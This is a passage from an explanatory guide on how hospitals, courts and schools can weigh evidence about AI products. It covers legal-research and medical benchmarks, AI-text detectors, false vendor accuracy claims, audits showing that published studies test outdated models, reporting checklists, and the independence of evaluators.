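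Both companies have since released newer products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes rapidly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools from both companies for surveying the law of all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state has a particular programme. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis's 64%; answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's "yes" answers were more often right, but the tool found only 29% of the provisions.

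These scores probably understate both products. Some of the researchers had built a rival tool, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors, they found that the answer key, compiled by government lawyers, had missed real provisions, and they corrected its score to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, although Lexis had also named two states that the key wrongly left out. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

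In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three legal products and ChatGPT scored 74–78% on 200 research questions that law firms had supplied, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. But some of the companies Vals AI tested are its customers, and it lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores come from companies willing to have them published. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

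beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that lawyers need to check the sources even when the tool comes from a legal publisher.

### AI detectors and the Los Angeles chatbot

Schools buy software that estimates whether a pupil or a machine wrote an essay. Turnitin, which many already used to detect plagiarism, added such a detector in April 2023 and advertised a false-positive rate below 1%. That figure applied only to documents in which the detector judged more than a fifth of the text to be AI-written. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1% rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted in a year, and switched the detector off.

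A head teacher mostly needs to know what share of accused pupils are innocent, which depends on how many essays are AI-written as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI-written essays and, as advertised, wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 200 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 170 of those and 98 honest ones, so more than a third of the accused are innocent. If 3,000 are AI-written, fewer than 3% of the accused are innocent.

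The rate of false flags can also differ between groups of pupils. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The sample was small, the study did not test Turnitin's detector, and all seven tools are now old. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that Pangram, the best of three commercial detectors, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing. A district that rules out every detector because of the 2023 results is relying on old evidence. But the Chicago passages included reviews, news articles and novel excerpts, so a district would still need results for its own pupils' essays, including those by pupils learning English.

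The Los Angeles chatbot had no accuracy figure to check. The district launched "Ed" in March 2024 as a personal assistant that would guide each pupil and keep parents informed. Within about three months AllHere, the company that built it, had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. Federal prosecutors allege that in 2021 AllHere's founder told investors the company had earned $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. They also allege that the founder named New York City's and Atlanta's school systems as customers when AllHere had no contracts with them. Similar claims could also deceive a school district. Calling the two school systems would have tested the claim about customers and required no technical knowledge.

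### Regulators and accuracy claims

Regulators have mostly treated false accuracy claims as ordinary false advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that the figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. If it advertises such figures, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them.

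The US Federal Trade Commission has pursued two similar cases. In 2024 it said DoNotPay had never tested whether the output of its "robot lawyer" matched a human lawyer's work, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing, close to chance. The commission said Workado had built the detector on a model trained to classify only academic text, yet marketed it for all kinds of writing. The final order bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

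These actions came after customers had bought the products, and they reached only a few sellers. The absence of a case against a vendor therefore doesn't show that its claims are sound. Any buyer can still use the Texas settlement as a template and ask for the same two explanations before signing.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer needs no technical training to ask the questions below or to notice when an answer avoids them.

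| Question | What an adequate answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and which will we get? | The product version, the underlying model and the test date, with a promise of notice before any of them changes |
| What counts as an error, and out of what total? | A definition in plain words, the rate per answer or per patient, and how often the tool gave no answer |
| Whose cases did you test, and whom did you leave out? | The number and source of the cases, who chose them, every exclusion, and separate results for people like ours |
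| How did you know the right answer? | Qualified people who judged without knowing which system they were grading, and how often they disagreed |
| When it raises an alert or an accusation, how often is it right? | A figure worked out for a setting where the problem is about as common as it is in ours |
| Who ran the test, and who paid? | Names, any financial ties, the full report, and whether you could have stopped its publication |
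| May we test it on our own cases and publish what we find? | Yes, in the contract |
| Who uses it now? | Customers we can phone without you on the line |

A vendor could answer the first four questions well in a single paragraph. For example, a company selling a discharge-summary tool could write that it tested the March version on 400 consecutive discharges from two hospitals, excluding only patients who had died. Two doctors at each hospital, who didn't know which summaries were the tool's, found a drug missing from 6% of its summaries and 5% of their colleagues', and disagreed about one case in ten. The figures in this invented example are less impressive than "99.9% accurate", but a hospital could compare them with its own records and write them into the contract as a standard for the product to meet.

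Some honest vendors, especially small ones, won't have all of this. Thomson Reuters at least warns on its research tool's home page that the tool can produce inaccuracies. If a company says it hasn't measured something, the buyer can still run a small trial and check the output closely. If a company quotes a figure but won't say how it got it, the buyer should ignore the figure.

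## Published studies and the age of the models they test

Research papers usually include details that vendors avoid giving, such as the number of cases and how the researchers judged the answers, and the researchers seldom sell the product. But the models in these papers are often out of date, because a company can put a new model into its product within weeks, while a study of the old one can take a year or two to appear. Several researchers measured this delay in 2026, and in the larger counts the typical paper's model was more than a year old. How much that matters depends on what the paper concludes.

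### What researchers have tested

Medicine has the largest body of this research. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, about three a day. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the screening, and according to Gringras and Salahshoor it recognised about 91% of the studies that human reviewers judged relevant. More than three quarters of the studies used no real patient data; 1,704 set exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. Of the 1,048 that did use real data, only 19 were prospective randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a tool or not and then track what happens. Such trials are the best evidence of benefit, so hospitals will find very little research on whether models help patients or staff, although there is a great deal on what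 models know.

At least a quarter of the studies also had samples below 30. A model that gets 24 of 30 cases right scores 80%, but its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. Chen and colleagues also report that models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. That figure is easy to misread because it mixes early models with much later ones, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. Nearly two thirds of the tested models came from OpenAI, and 13% were Google's Gemini or Bard. A hospital whose vendor uses another company's model may find few studies that apply.

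Courts and schools have less information to rely on. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for the test settings, such as the prompt, the reasoning mode and the tools the model could use, in 3,052 papers whose full text they could process. Of these, 705 were about education and 84 about law. None of the 789 papers reported every setting that applied to its model.

### How old the models are

*Model age* is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Irene Gabashvili measured it across several research fields in *When Technology Outruns Science*, and Carlo Iacono did so for a small collection of papers in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), covered only the medical literature. Gringras and Salahshoor instead compared the ability of each tested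 model with that of the best model available at the time of the test.

| Audit | What it covers | Measure of the delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Technology Outruns Science* | 1,845 publications that evaluate language models, 2023 to November 2026 | Days from the release of the newest model tested to publication | Median 474 days |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 11,628 records in the PubMed database, January 2023 to June 2026 (delay measurable for 5,775) | Quarters since the latest release in the newest model family that the title or abstract names | Mean up from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters |
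| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 papers, 2022 to April 2026 (12,668 with a score) | Points behind the best available model on Epoch AI's index of ability | Median 10.45 points |
| *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* | 40 hand-picked papers, July 2025 to July 2026 | Days from the release of the newest model tested to publication | Median 281 days |

Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, a gap about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available model gained roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind.

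Gabashvili found that median model age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because ChatGPT had come out only in late 2022, so its models were still new.

By the time a paper appears, the model it tests has usually been *superseded*, meaning that the same developer has released a newer one. This does not imply that the paper's result is wrong. Gabashvili could identify a successor with a known release date for 1,809 of the publications, and 91% of those publications appeared after the successor. For papers published in 2026, the share was 97%.

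Kim and colleagues did a similar count in the *Journal of Endourology* (2026), using 5,343 medical papers that named a specific model. Gabashvili reports that the median model in their count was 14.2 months old at publication, and that newer releases were already out for 94% of the papers. The health-related papers in Gabashvili's own sample also have a median of 14.2 months. The two samples may well share many papers, so the match is a useful check on the counting but weaker evidence than two separate results would be.

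### Where the audits disagree

The gap between 281 and 474 days is mostly due to which papers each sample included. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, make up 14 of Iacono's 40 papers (35%) but 8% of Gabashvili's 1,845. In Iacono's collection, the newest model in the median preprint was 56 days old, compared with 395 days for the median journal article. Iacono chose the papers for variety, so the 281-day figure applies only to those 40.

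Findings also differ on whether the delay is still growing. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that the mean delay reached its highest level in 2026, while Gabashvili reports that the median dipped that year. Both can be right, because a few very old models raise a mean much more than a median. In Gabashvili's data, the tenth of papers with the oldest models tested models at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026.

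The delay in medical papers has risen partly because some researchers keep testing model families that get no new releases, and these grow one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean delay would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329, so moving to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753).

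The authors' release dates exaggerate the last part of the rise. They assigned the dates by hand, and their table lists no release after 2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. So a paper from that spring on the newest model could look months out of date. The table also treats the Chinese model family Kimi as discontinued since 2023, yet Iacono lists a new Kimi model in July 2026.

In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points for all papers, but only 3.52 for the 746 scored papers that state when the researchers ran the test. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median fell to 3.83 points. That is close to the figure for the dated papers, which would make sense if researchers typically run their tests about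 a year before they publish. Researchers careful enough to record the date may also be more likely to pick a recent model, and the audit can't separate the two explanations.

For a hospital or school reading the paper, it is more useful to know how far behind the model is at publication than on the day of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor came close to measuring this when they assumed no delay between testing and publication. The median gap was then 14.84 points, or about fourteen months of progress, which is in line with the ages that Gabashvili and Kim found by counting days. Researchers probably often start with a fairly recent model, with most of the gap developing before anyone reads the result.

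### Which model "ChatGPT" refers to

All these figures depend on knowing which model a paper tested, and many papers identify it only as "ChatGPT". An auditor who assumes this means a 2022 model will conclude that a 2025 study tested a three-year-old model, even if the researchers used the version that was current at the time.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues do something close to this when they file "ChatGPT" under GPT-3.5, a family they class as discontinued, with its last release in the first quarter of 2023. The 2,070 records that name ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 have a median delay of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for those that name GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. The published search patterns seem to make the problem worse. The pattern for GPT-4 looks for a word that starts with "GPT", so an abstract that says only "ChatGPT-4o" would count as GPT-3.5.

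Their method also errs in the opposite direction. It counts a model described only as "GPT-4" as the newest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out, even if the study used the original from March 2023. The two errors partly offset each other, but nobody has calculated the net effect.

Gringras and Salahshoor first made a similar assumption, treating every "ChatGPT" without a version as a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023. They then tried other interpretations of the name, which appears without a version in 2,659 of the papers they reviewed.

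| Reading of an unversioned "ChatGPT" | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-3.5 | 10.45 |
| The likely model for the date, which is GPT-4o from May 2024 | 9.01 |
| Leave out every paper that uses the name | 7.49 |
| The best model that any ChatGPT subscriber could use at the time | 2.21 |

The full texts suggest that the truth lies between the extremes. In 189 papers, the abstract said "ChatGPT" and the body named the actual model. Labeling these models as GPT-3.5 overstated the gap in 119 papers and was about right in the other 70. The most generous reading also seems too generous, because 46 of the 75 such papers with tests after GPT-4o came out had used an older model. Using the actual model names left the median at 10.45, but it could not have moved much because only 189 of the 12,668 papers could be corrected.

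The vague name therefore makes the delay look longer than it is, perhaps by a lot in the medical audit, but it explains only part of it. Gabashvili left out papers whose model version was too unclear to date and still found a median delay of 474 days. Readers can often work out which model a paper tested by checking the methods section for its full name, or at least for the month of the test and whether the researchers had a free or a paid account.

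### Peer review or the choice of model

Journal delays explain only part of the age of the models in published studies. Gabashvili examined 545 journal articles that gave the date on which the journal received the manuscript. The median model was 299 days old on that date, and publication took a median of 137 days more. Of the 494 articles published after the release of a successor to the model they tested, 398 (80.6%) reached the journal after that release too. Instant peer review would have got only the other 96 into print before the successor.

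Journals may still be responsible for some of the delay before submission. The submission date is when the journal that eventually published the article received it, so if two other journals had already rejected the paper, the months they spent reviewing it count as time before submission.

Preprints are posted without peer review, so they offer another test. In Gabashvili's sample, the median model was 218 days old when a preprint went online and 299 days old when a journal received a manuscript. The difference was 109 days after adjustment for year and for how the papers were found, but it was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that also accounted for which model each paper tested. The preprints and the articles are different papers by different teams, and the teams that post preprints may work faster or care more about recent models.

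Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials are out of date mainly because of which models researchers choose to test, and less because trials take a long time. Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 36 (62%) tested a family that Bin Tareaf and colleagues class as discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 tested families still under development and showed no more delay than other kinds of study.

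Their measure can't support that conclusion, because it assumes that every paper naming GPT-4 tested the latest GPT-4 release at the time of publication. A two-year trial of the 2023 model is assigned the same delay as a preprint published at the same time whose tests were run a week earlier. The measure therefore can't identify slow trials in that group. The 62% has a similar problem. A team that reasonably chose the ordinary ChatGPT for a trial in 2023 and published in 2025 would still count as testing a discontinued model. "Discontinued" here also means only that the authors list no release after 2023, and the count includes papers that name "ChatGPT" without a version.

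Researchers' choices clearly also play some part in how old the tested models are. Iacono found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, though no journal had delayed them. Researchers may stay with an old model because it is cheap, because their ethics approval names it, or because they want to compare their results with earlier ones. Some authors do seem to add newer models during revision, since in 11 of Gabashvili's articles the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript.

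Most of the ageing, then, happens before the manuscript reaches the journal that publishes it. The audits don't show how much of that time is due to slow research, earlier rejections or starting with a model that was already old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model along the way. That would help whatever the main cause is, although a trial that changed its model halfway would no longer show clearly how well either version works.

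### What a newer model would change

None of the audits reran any experiments, so they don't show how many old conclusions are now wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that how far a model lags behind the frontier doesn't measure how wrong a paper is. They also tested the popular suspicion that papers with negative conclusions about AI used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no reliable difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error that included zero. A hospital shouldn't dismiss a discouraging study by assuming that it used a poor model.

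Sometimes a study's findings no longer apply after an update. Epic's second sepsis model outperformed the first wherever researchers ran both, so a hospital relying on the 2021 study would now misjudge the newer model, though not the older one. Few researchers make such comparisons. In Iacono's collection, 35 of the 40 papers included a model that its developer had already superseded, and only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor.

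Iacono uses the term *claim currency* for the extent to which a conclusion still holds after the systems have changed, and argues that readers should judge it separately for each claim. One paper can contain an outdated score and an observation about people that still holds. The table below adapts Iacono's list of claim types.

| Type of claim | Examples | How it is likely to age | What a reader can do |
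|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do now, or which system is best | An accuracy score, a ranking, "AI cannot do this" | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test software | Check the version and date, and look for a newer test before relying on it |
| How a product behaves in service | Refusals, speed, cost, use of tools | Fast, when the product, its settings or the way users reach it change | Ask the vendor what has changed since the study |
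| How and why a system fails | Kinds of error, effects of different prompts | Varies, since the pattern can outlast the score | Try a few of the reported failures on the current version |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, the way staff work | Often more slowly, though the model still matters | Ask whether the effect depends on how able the model is |

This is one author's proposal, and Iacono says nobody has validated it. No study shows that two readers would put the same claim in the same row, or that claims in the last row stay valid longer. It is more useful for prompting questions than for predicting when a claim will go out of date.

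Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial of people seeking medical advice from chatbots tested only three models, a limitation that Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has criticized, according to Axios. One of the models, GPT-4o, was about 21 months old when the trial appeared, somewhat older than the model in the typical paper. Its age matters much more for some of the trial's findings than for others.

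The scores the models got on their own belong in the first row. They were already at 94.9%, so newer models can add about five points at most. A ranking of the three models is of little use to a buyer today.

The trial's main result concerns people using chatbots, and a better model would improve it less than one might expect. Participants using a chatbot succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, which is about 36% of the rate the models achieved alone. If the same share of a perfect model's answers failed to reach the user, participants would still succeed only about 36% of the time, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the conversation between user and chatbot.

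People will probably still leave out symptoms and overlook correct suggestions, the habits behind the loss, when they use chatbots newer than GPT-4o. How much harm these habits do depends on the chatbot, so the 34.5% figure applies only to the three 2024 chatbots tested.

The comparison with ordinary methods also becomes outdated, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. A repeat of the trial would compare one use of AI with another, so the difference between the groups could shrink even if chatbots had improved substantially.

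On this evidence, a hospital considering a chatbot for patients should make sure that any test of the product uses people who describe their symptoms in their own words, because complete written cases will probably make the product look far better than it is. The hospital shouldn't quote 34.5% as the product's success rate. Living evidence reviews collect randomised trials of AI tutoring, which should be read in the same way.

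### Checking what a paper tested

Abstracts often leave out the details a reader needs to judge how current a study is. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general when the researchers tested only particular models (the margin of error runs from about 47% to 58%), and such abstracts are becoming more common. A sentence like "language models fail at diagnosis" may rest on one cheap model with its reasoning mode off, and a newspaper or policy briefing will usually repeat it without naming the model.

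Even specialists struggle to identify the main model a paper tested. Two people coded a sample of papers for Gringras and Salahshoor, and they agreed on the main model in only 72% of the 177 papers that both judged relevant. For the full set of papers, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to read the titles and abstracts, so some of their figures contain reading errors too.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the 58 randomised trials gave a version, an access date or a comparable detail. They looked only at titles and abstracts, however, and the body of a paper often says more, so it is worth checking the methods section before ruling a paper out. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier check of 159 papers in leading medical journals, which found that 96.9% named the model version somewhere but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries.

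Gringras and Salahshoor have written a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to get authors to report these things. Readers can also use it to find what a paper leaves out.

| Part of the checklist | What the paper should state | What a gap means for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The exact version, the provider and form of access, and the dates of the test | The result may describe a model that no one can identify or still use |
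| The comparison | Why the researchers chose a large or small model, whether they claim to describe the best AI or only this kind, and what they compared it with | A weak score may say nothing about stronger models, and a good one may be no better than current practice |
| The settings | Reasoning mode and effort, tools and search, surrounding software, and prompts | The product on offer may perform quite differently |
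| The conclusion | The number of runs per question, the model's sampling settings, and whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence | A single lucky or unlucky run may have produced the score |

The authors call three items essential: the exact model version, the level of ability the paper claims to describe, and the reasoning mode, if the model has one. Their longer specification instead lists the version and the test date as essential, and they say they have yet to reconcile the two lists. For a hospital, court or school, the date belongs on the short list, because when the model's name is vague, only the date lets a reader work out the rest.

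VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist that was open for comment in 2026. Nobody has shown that papers which follow it lead to better decisions, and a paper can satisfy all 13 items and still test the wrong question on too few cases. Readers who rejected every paper that fell short would also have almost nothing left to read, because only 1.2% of the 3,052 papers whose settings Gringras and Salahshoor examined reported all the ones that applied. The checklist is more useful for deciding how far to trust a paper than for deciding whether to read it. Gringras and Salahshoor also offer a free web tool, FRONTIERLAG, where readers can paste an article's identifying number (its DOI) to see how far behind its model was.

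Axios mentions a study, led by a researcher at Brown University, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The models tested included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. A school district considering a counselling chatbot would want to know which models committed which breaches, and whether those models had instructions like those in the product it is considering. The study can't show that a chatbot on sale in late 2026 commits the same breaches, but it does give the district a list of breaches to try to provoke, with adults playing the pupils, before any child uses the product.

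## Independent evaluators

Hospitals, courts and schools can supplement vendors' own figures and journal articles about older models with results from independent evaluators. Some keep a set of tests ready and can run it on a new model within weeks. But evaluators differ in how independent they are, and many test something other than the product a buyer is considering.

### From access to report

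An evaluator first needs access to the system. For a product already on sale, opening an account may be enough, but testing an unreleased model requires an agreement with its developer. The evaluator then chooses the tasks and something to compare the system with, collects and marks the answers, and publishes a report, often after the developer has had a chance to correct mistakes.

Vals AI documented how it tested legal research tools in a study where three legal products and ChatGPT outscored lawyers. It put out an open call and tested only products whose vendors agreed to take part. The law firms that supplied the questions also wrote model answers, and no vendor saw the questions or model answers beforehand. In the first three weeks of July 2025, Vals sent every question to every product at least three times. Lawyers at a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions with any tool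 except generative AI. At least two graders scored each answer after Vals removed details that would reveal who had written it.

Some of Vals's choices affected the scores. The products got each question with no chance of a follow-up, which isn't how lawyers use them. The questions also named the jurisdiction to search, which saved the products a step. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and probably lost points for leaving out things the model answers contained, so some of their deficit may come from brevity, which a busy judge would welcome.

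Vals AI's legal research report came out on 16 October, about three months after the tests, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. That is fast compared with the 474-day median for published studies, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, between the tests and the report. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists the ChatGPT in the test as GPT-4, so anyone who opened ChatGPT after reading the report was probably using a different model.

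### General models

Four of the best-known evaluators test general-purpose models. Epoch AI runs the FrontierMath benchmark. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Commerce Department. Both test models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, sometimes before release.

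The four evaluators' results can correct a hospital's general beliefs about AI. An administrator who believes that models can't handle long tasks could find out from METR whether that is still true. But none of them tests whether a product writes a complete discharge summary or explains fractions well. Buyers with questions like these need an evaluator in their own field.

### Tests for medicine, law and schools

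In health, a team at Stanford built MedHELM, a set of 37 benchmarks for medical work such as writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports how nine models did on it. For schools, Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed AI assistants for teachers. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a part of that assessment in which researchers asked two of the tools for plans to manage a pupil's behaviour. The table lists these evaluations alongside the one by Vals.

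| | Legal research | Medical tasks | Teacher assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of tests and report | Tested July 2025, published October 2025 | Preprint May 2025, journal article January 2026 | Published August 2025 |
| Systems | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT Team | Nine models released between May 2024 and February 2025, most identified by a dated version | Google's Gemini in Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool |
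| Tasks | 200 questions from law firms | 37 benchmarks, 14 of them private | Typical teachers' requests, including behaviour plans |
| Comparison | Lawyers without generative AI | The other models | For behaviour plans, the same request with a different pupil's name |
| Result | Products 74–78%, lawyers 69% | DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each won 66% of head-to-head comparisons | Moderate risk overall; plans differed with the race a name suggested |

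MedHELM's headline figure, the win rate, makes the models look further apart than they were. DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 23%, but their average scores were 0.75 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that is slightly better on most tests wins most of its comparisons. A win rate also depends on which other models are included, so an unchanged model's rate will fall when stronger ones are added.

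Scores for different kinds of work aren't comparable either, because the work is graded differently. The models got 0.74–0.85 for writing clinical notes, which three AI models graded, and 0.53–0.63 for administration, where most tasks had one right answer that the model had to match exactly. The gap therefore doesn't show that a hospital should trust AI with notes before paperwork. To check the AI graders, the team had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.47 between the AI graders and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. So the AI graders are about as good a guide as one more clinician would be, and clinicians disagree a lot about what makes a good answer.

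The team also argues that general rankings can't predict medical ability, because GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile on those rankings to the 56th on MedHELM. The claim is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it because the two percentiles seem to come from different sets of models. Fifth place among nine models is the 56th percentile, and no place among nine gives the 80th.

MedHELM also shows how an evaluator can stay more current than a journal. When the article appeared online in January 2026, the newest model it covered was eleven months old. But the team also keeps a public leaderboard, and on 5 February GPT-5, which isn't in the article, led it with a win rate of 0.703, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026). A hospital that wants to use MedHELM should check the date of the newest model on the leaderboard.

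MedHELM tests only models. A study of 11 AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, is closer to what a buyer needs to know. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, 30 raters who didn't know the source of each note compared the scribes with 18 human note takers on five recorded consultations. The human notes scored higher in all five. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) adds that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. This doesn't contradict MedHELM's good scores for notes, since MedHELM had no human comparison group. However, the study covered only five consultations, and a doctor in a clinic would correct the scribe's draft before signing it.

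Other health evaluators study wider effects or issue warnings. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) found that the few peer-reviewed studies of AI scribes had mixed results. The institute also expected scribes to lead to higher-level billing codes, which could raise the cost of care even if every code is correct, an effect that a test of note quality would miss. ECRI, a non-profit that has long tested medical equipment, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. A hospital can use that warning to decide where to look for problems, but not to choose the safer chatbot.

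A school could repeat Common Sense Media's test of AI-written behaviour plans. The researchers described the same struggling pupil many times, using names that Americans tend to associate with either white or Black children, and compared the plans. Many of the plans looked reasonable on their own, and the difference between the two groups appeared only across the whole set, so a teacher who used the tool for one pupil would probably never have noticed it. Since the makers can change these tools at any time, a district that relies on the finding should repeat the test on the current version.

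Most of Common Sense Media's work is closer to safety inspection than to measurement. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Google's Gemini for schools as high risk, partly because Gemini treats an eleven-year-old like a school leaver and administrators can't switch off features such as mental health support. In July, Common Sense Media went further and called the AI features in Google Search an unacceptable risk to children, according to CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*. Such ratings help districts write their rules, but they don't show whether pupils learn more with a tool.

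Certification is even weaker evidence. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, certifies products as responsibly designed based on material the developer submits. In health, the accreditor URAC and the Consumer Technology Association announced AI certification programmes in 2025. Such certificates mostly cover how a company works, such as whether it has a process for finding bias. A buyer can reasonably prefer a certified vendor, but should still ask how often the product makes mistakes.

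### Who pays, who gives access and who can stop publication

OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark shows how a conflict of interest can stay hidden. Epoch AI didn't make the funding public until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Epoch later said it should have been more open. Its check for leaked solutions found no sign of any on the hardest tier, but anyone who saw the first score before learning of the funding could have taken it for a result from a wholly independent test.

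Vendors' control over publication can distort results even when the evaluator does everything else well. Vals lets vendors withdraw, and at least two have done so. LawSites reports that vLex agreed to take part in the research study and then withdrew, saying that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never signed up for that study. Earlier that year, LexisNexis had pulled Lexis+ AI out of Vals's first report after the evaluation had begun, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

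Withdrawals can make the published results look better than the full results. Suppose six products score 60, 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80, and lawyers score 69. The products average 70, and half of them beat the lawyers. If the two weakest withdraw, the published average is 74 and three quarters of the products beat the lawyers. Every published score is correct, but a court that reads the report will think better of legal AI than it should. Nobody outside Vals and the vendors knows whether the products that actually withdrew had done badly, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

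If Vals had not offered a veto, it might have had fewer products to test. Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), by a Thomson Reuters vice-president, describes how experienced attorneys reviewed the company's product on 50 tasks. The company's complaint that simple test questions don't resemble legal work is fair. But when a company stays out of the outside test and reports results from its own, buyers have to trust its choice of tasks.

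Vendors have less control over evaluators who use ordinary accounts. Anyone can sign up for an AI teaching assistant, so a vendor can't easily stop Common Sense Media from testing it or publishing the results. But these testers learn little about which model they are using or what the vendor changed recently. Deeper access gives evaluators that information but makes them depend on the company that grants it.

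Financial ties don't always bias results. The first version of *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had Microsoft staff among its co-authors, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. An OpenAI model did tie for first place, but with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders can rerun the 16 public benchmarks, although only the team can run the 14 private ones. Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 and rates OpenAI's products, so a school should give more weight to its specific findings, which others can repeat, than to its overall labels. Government evaluators don't depend on fees from developers, but they have interests too. The US center belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry, which matters when it compares American models with Chinese ones.

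### AI Assurance Levels

Most outside assessments of general models use only public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under a private contract and can influence the scope, timing and what the evaluator publishes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit, in which outside experts check a leading developer's safety and security claims against confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an outsider can rely on the result.

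| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What a buyer could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | A short test found no glaring problem with this system | Abilities that need more skilled elicitation; gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
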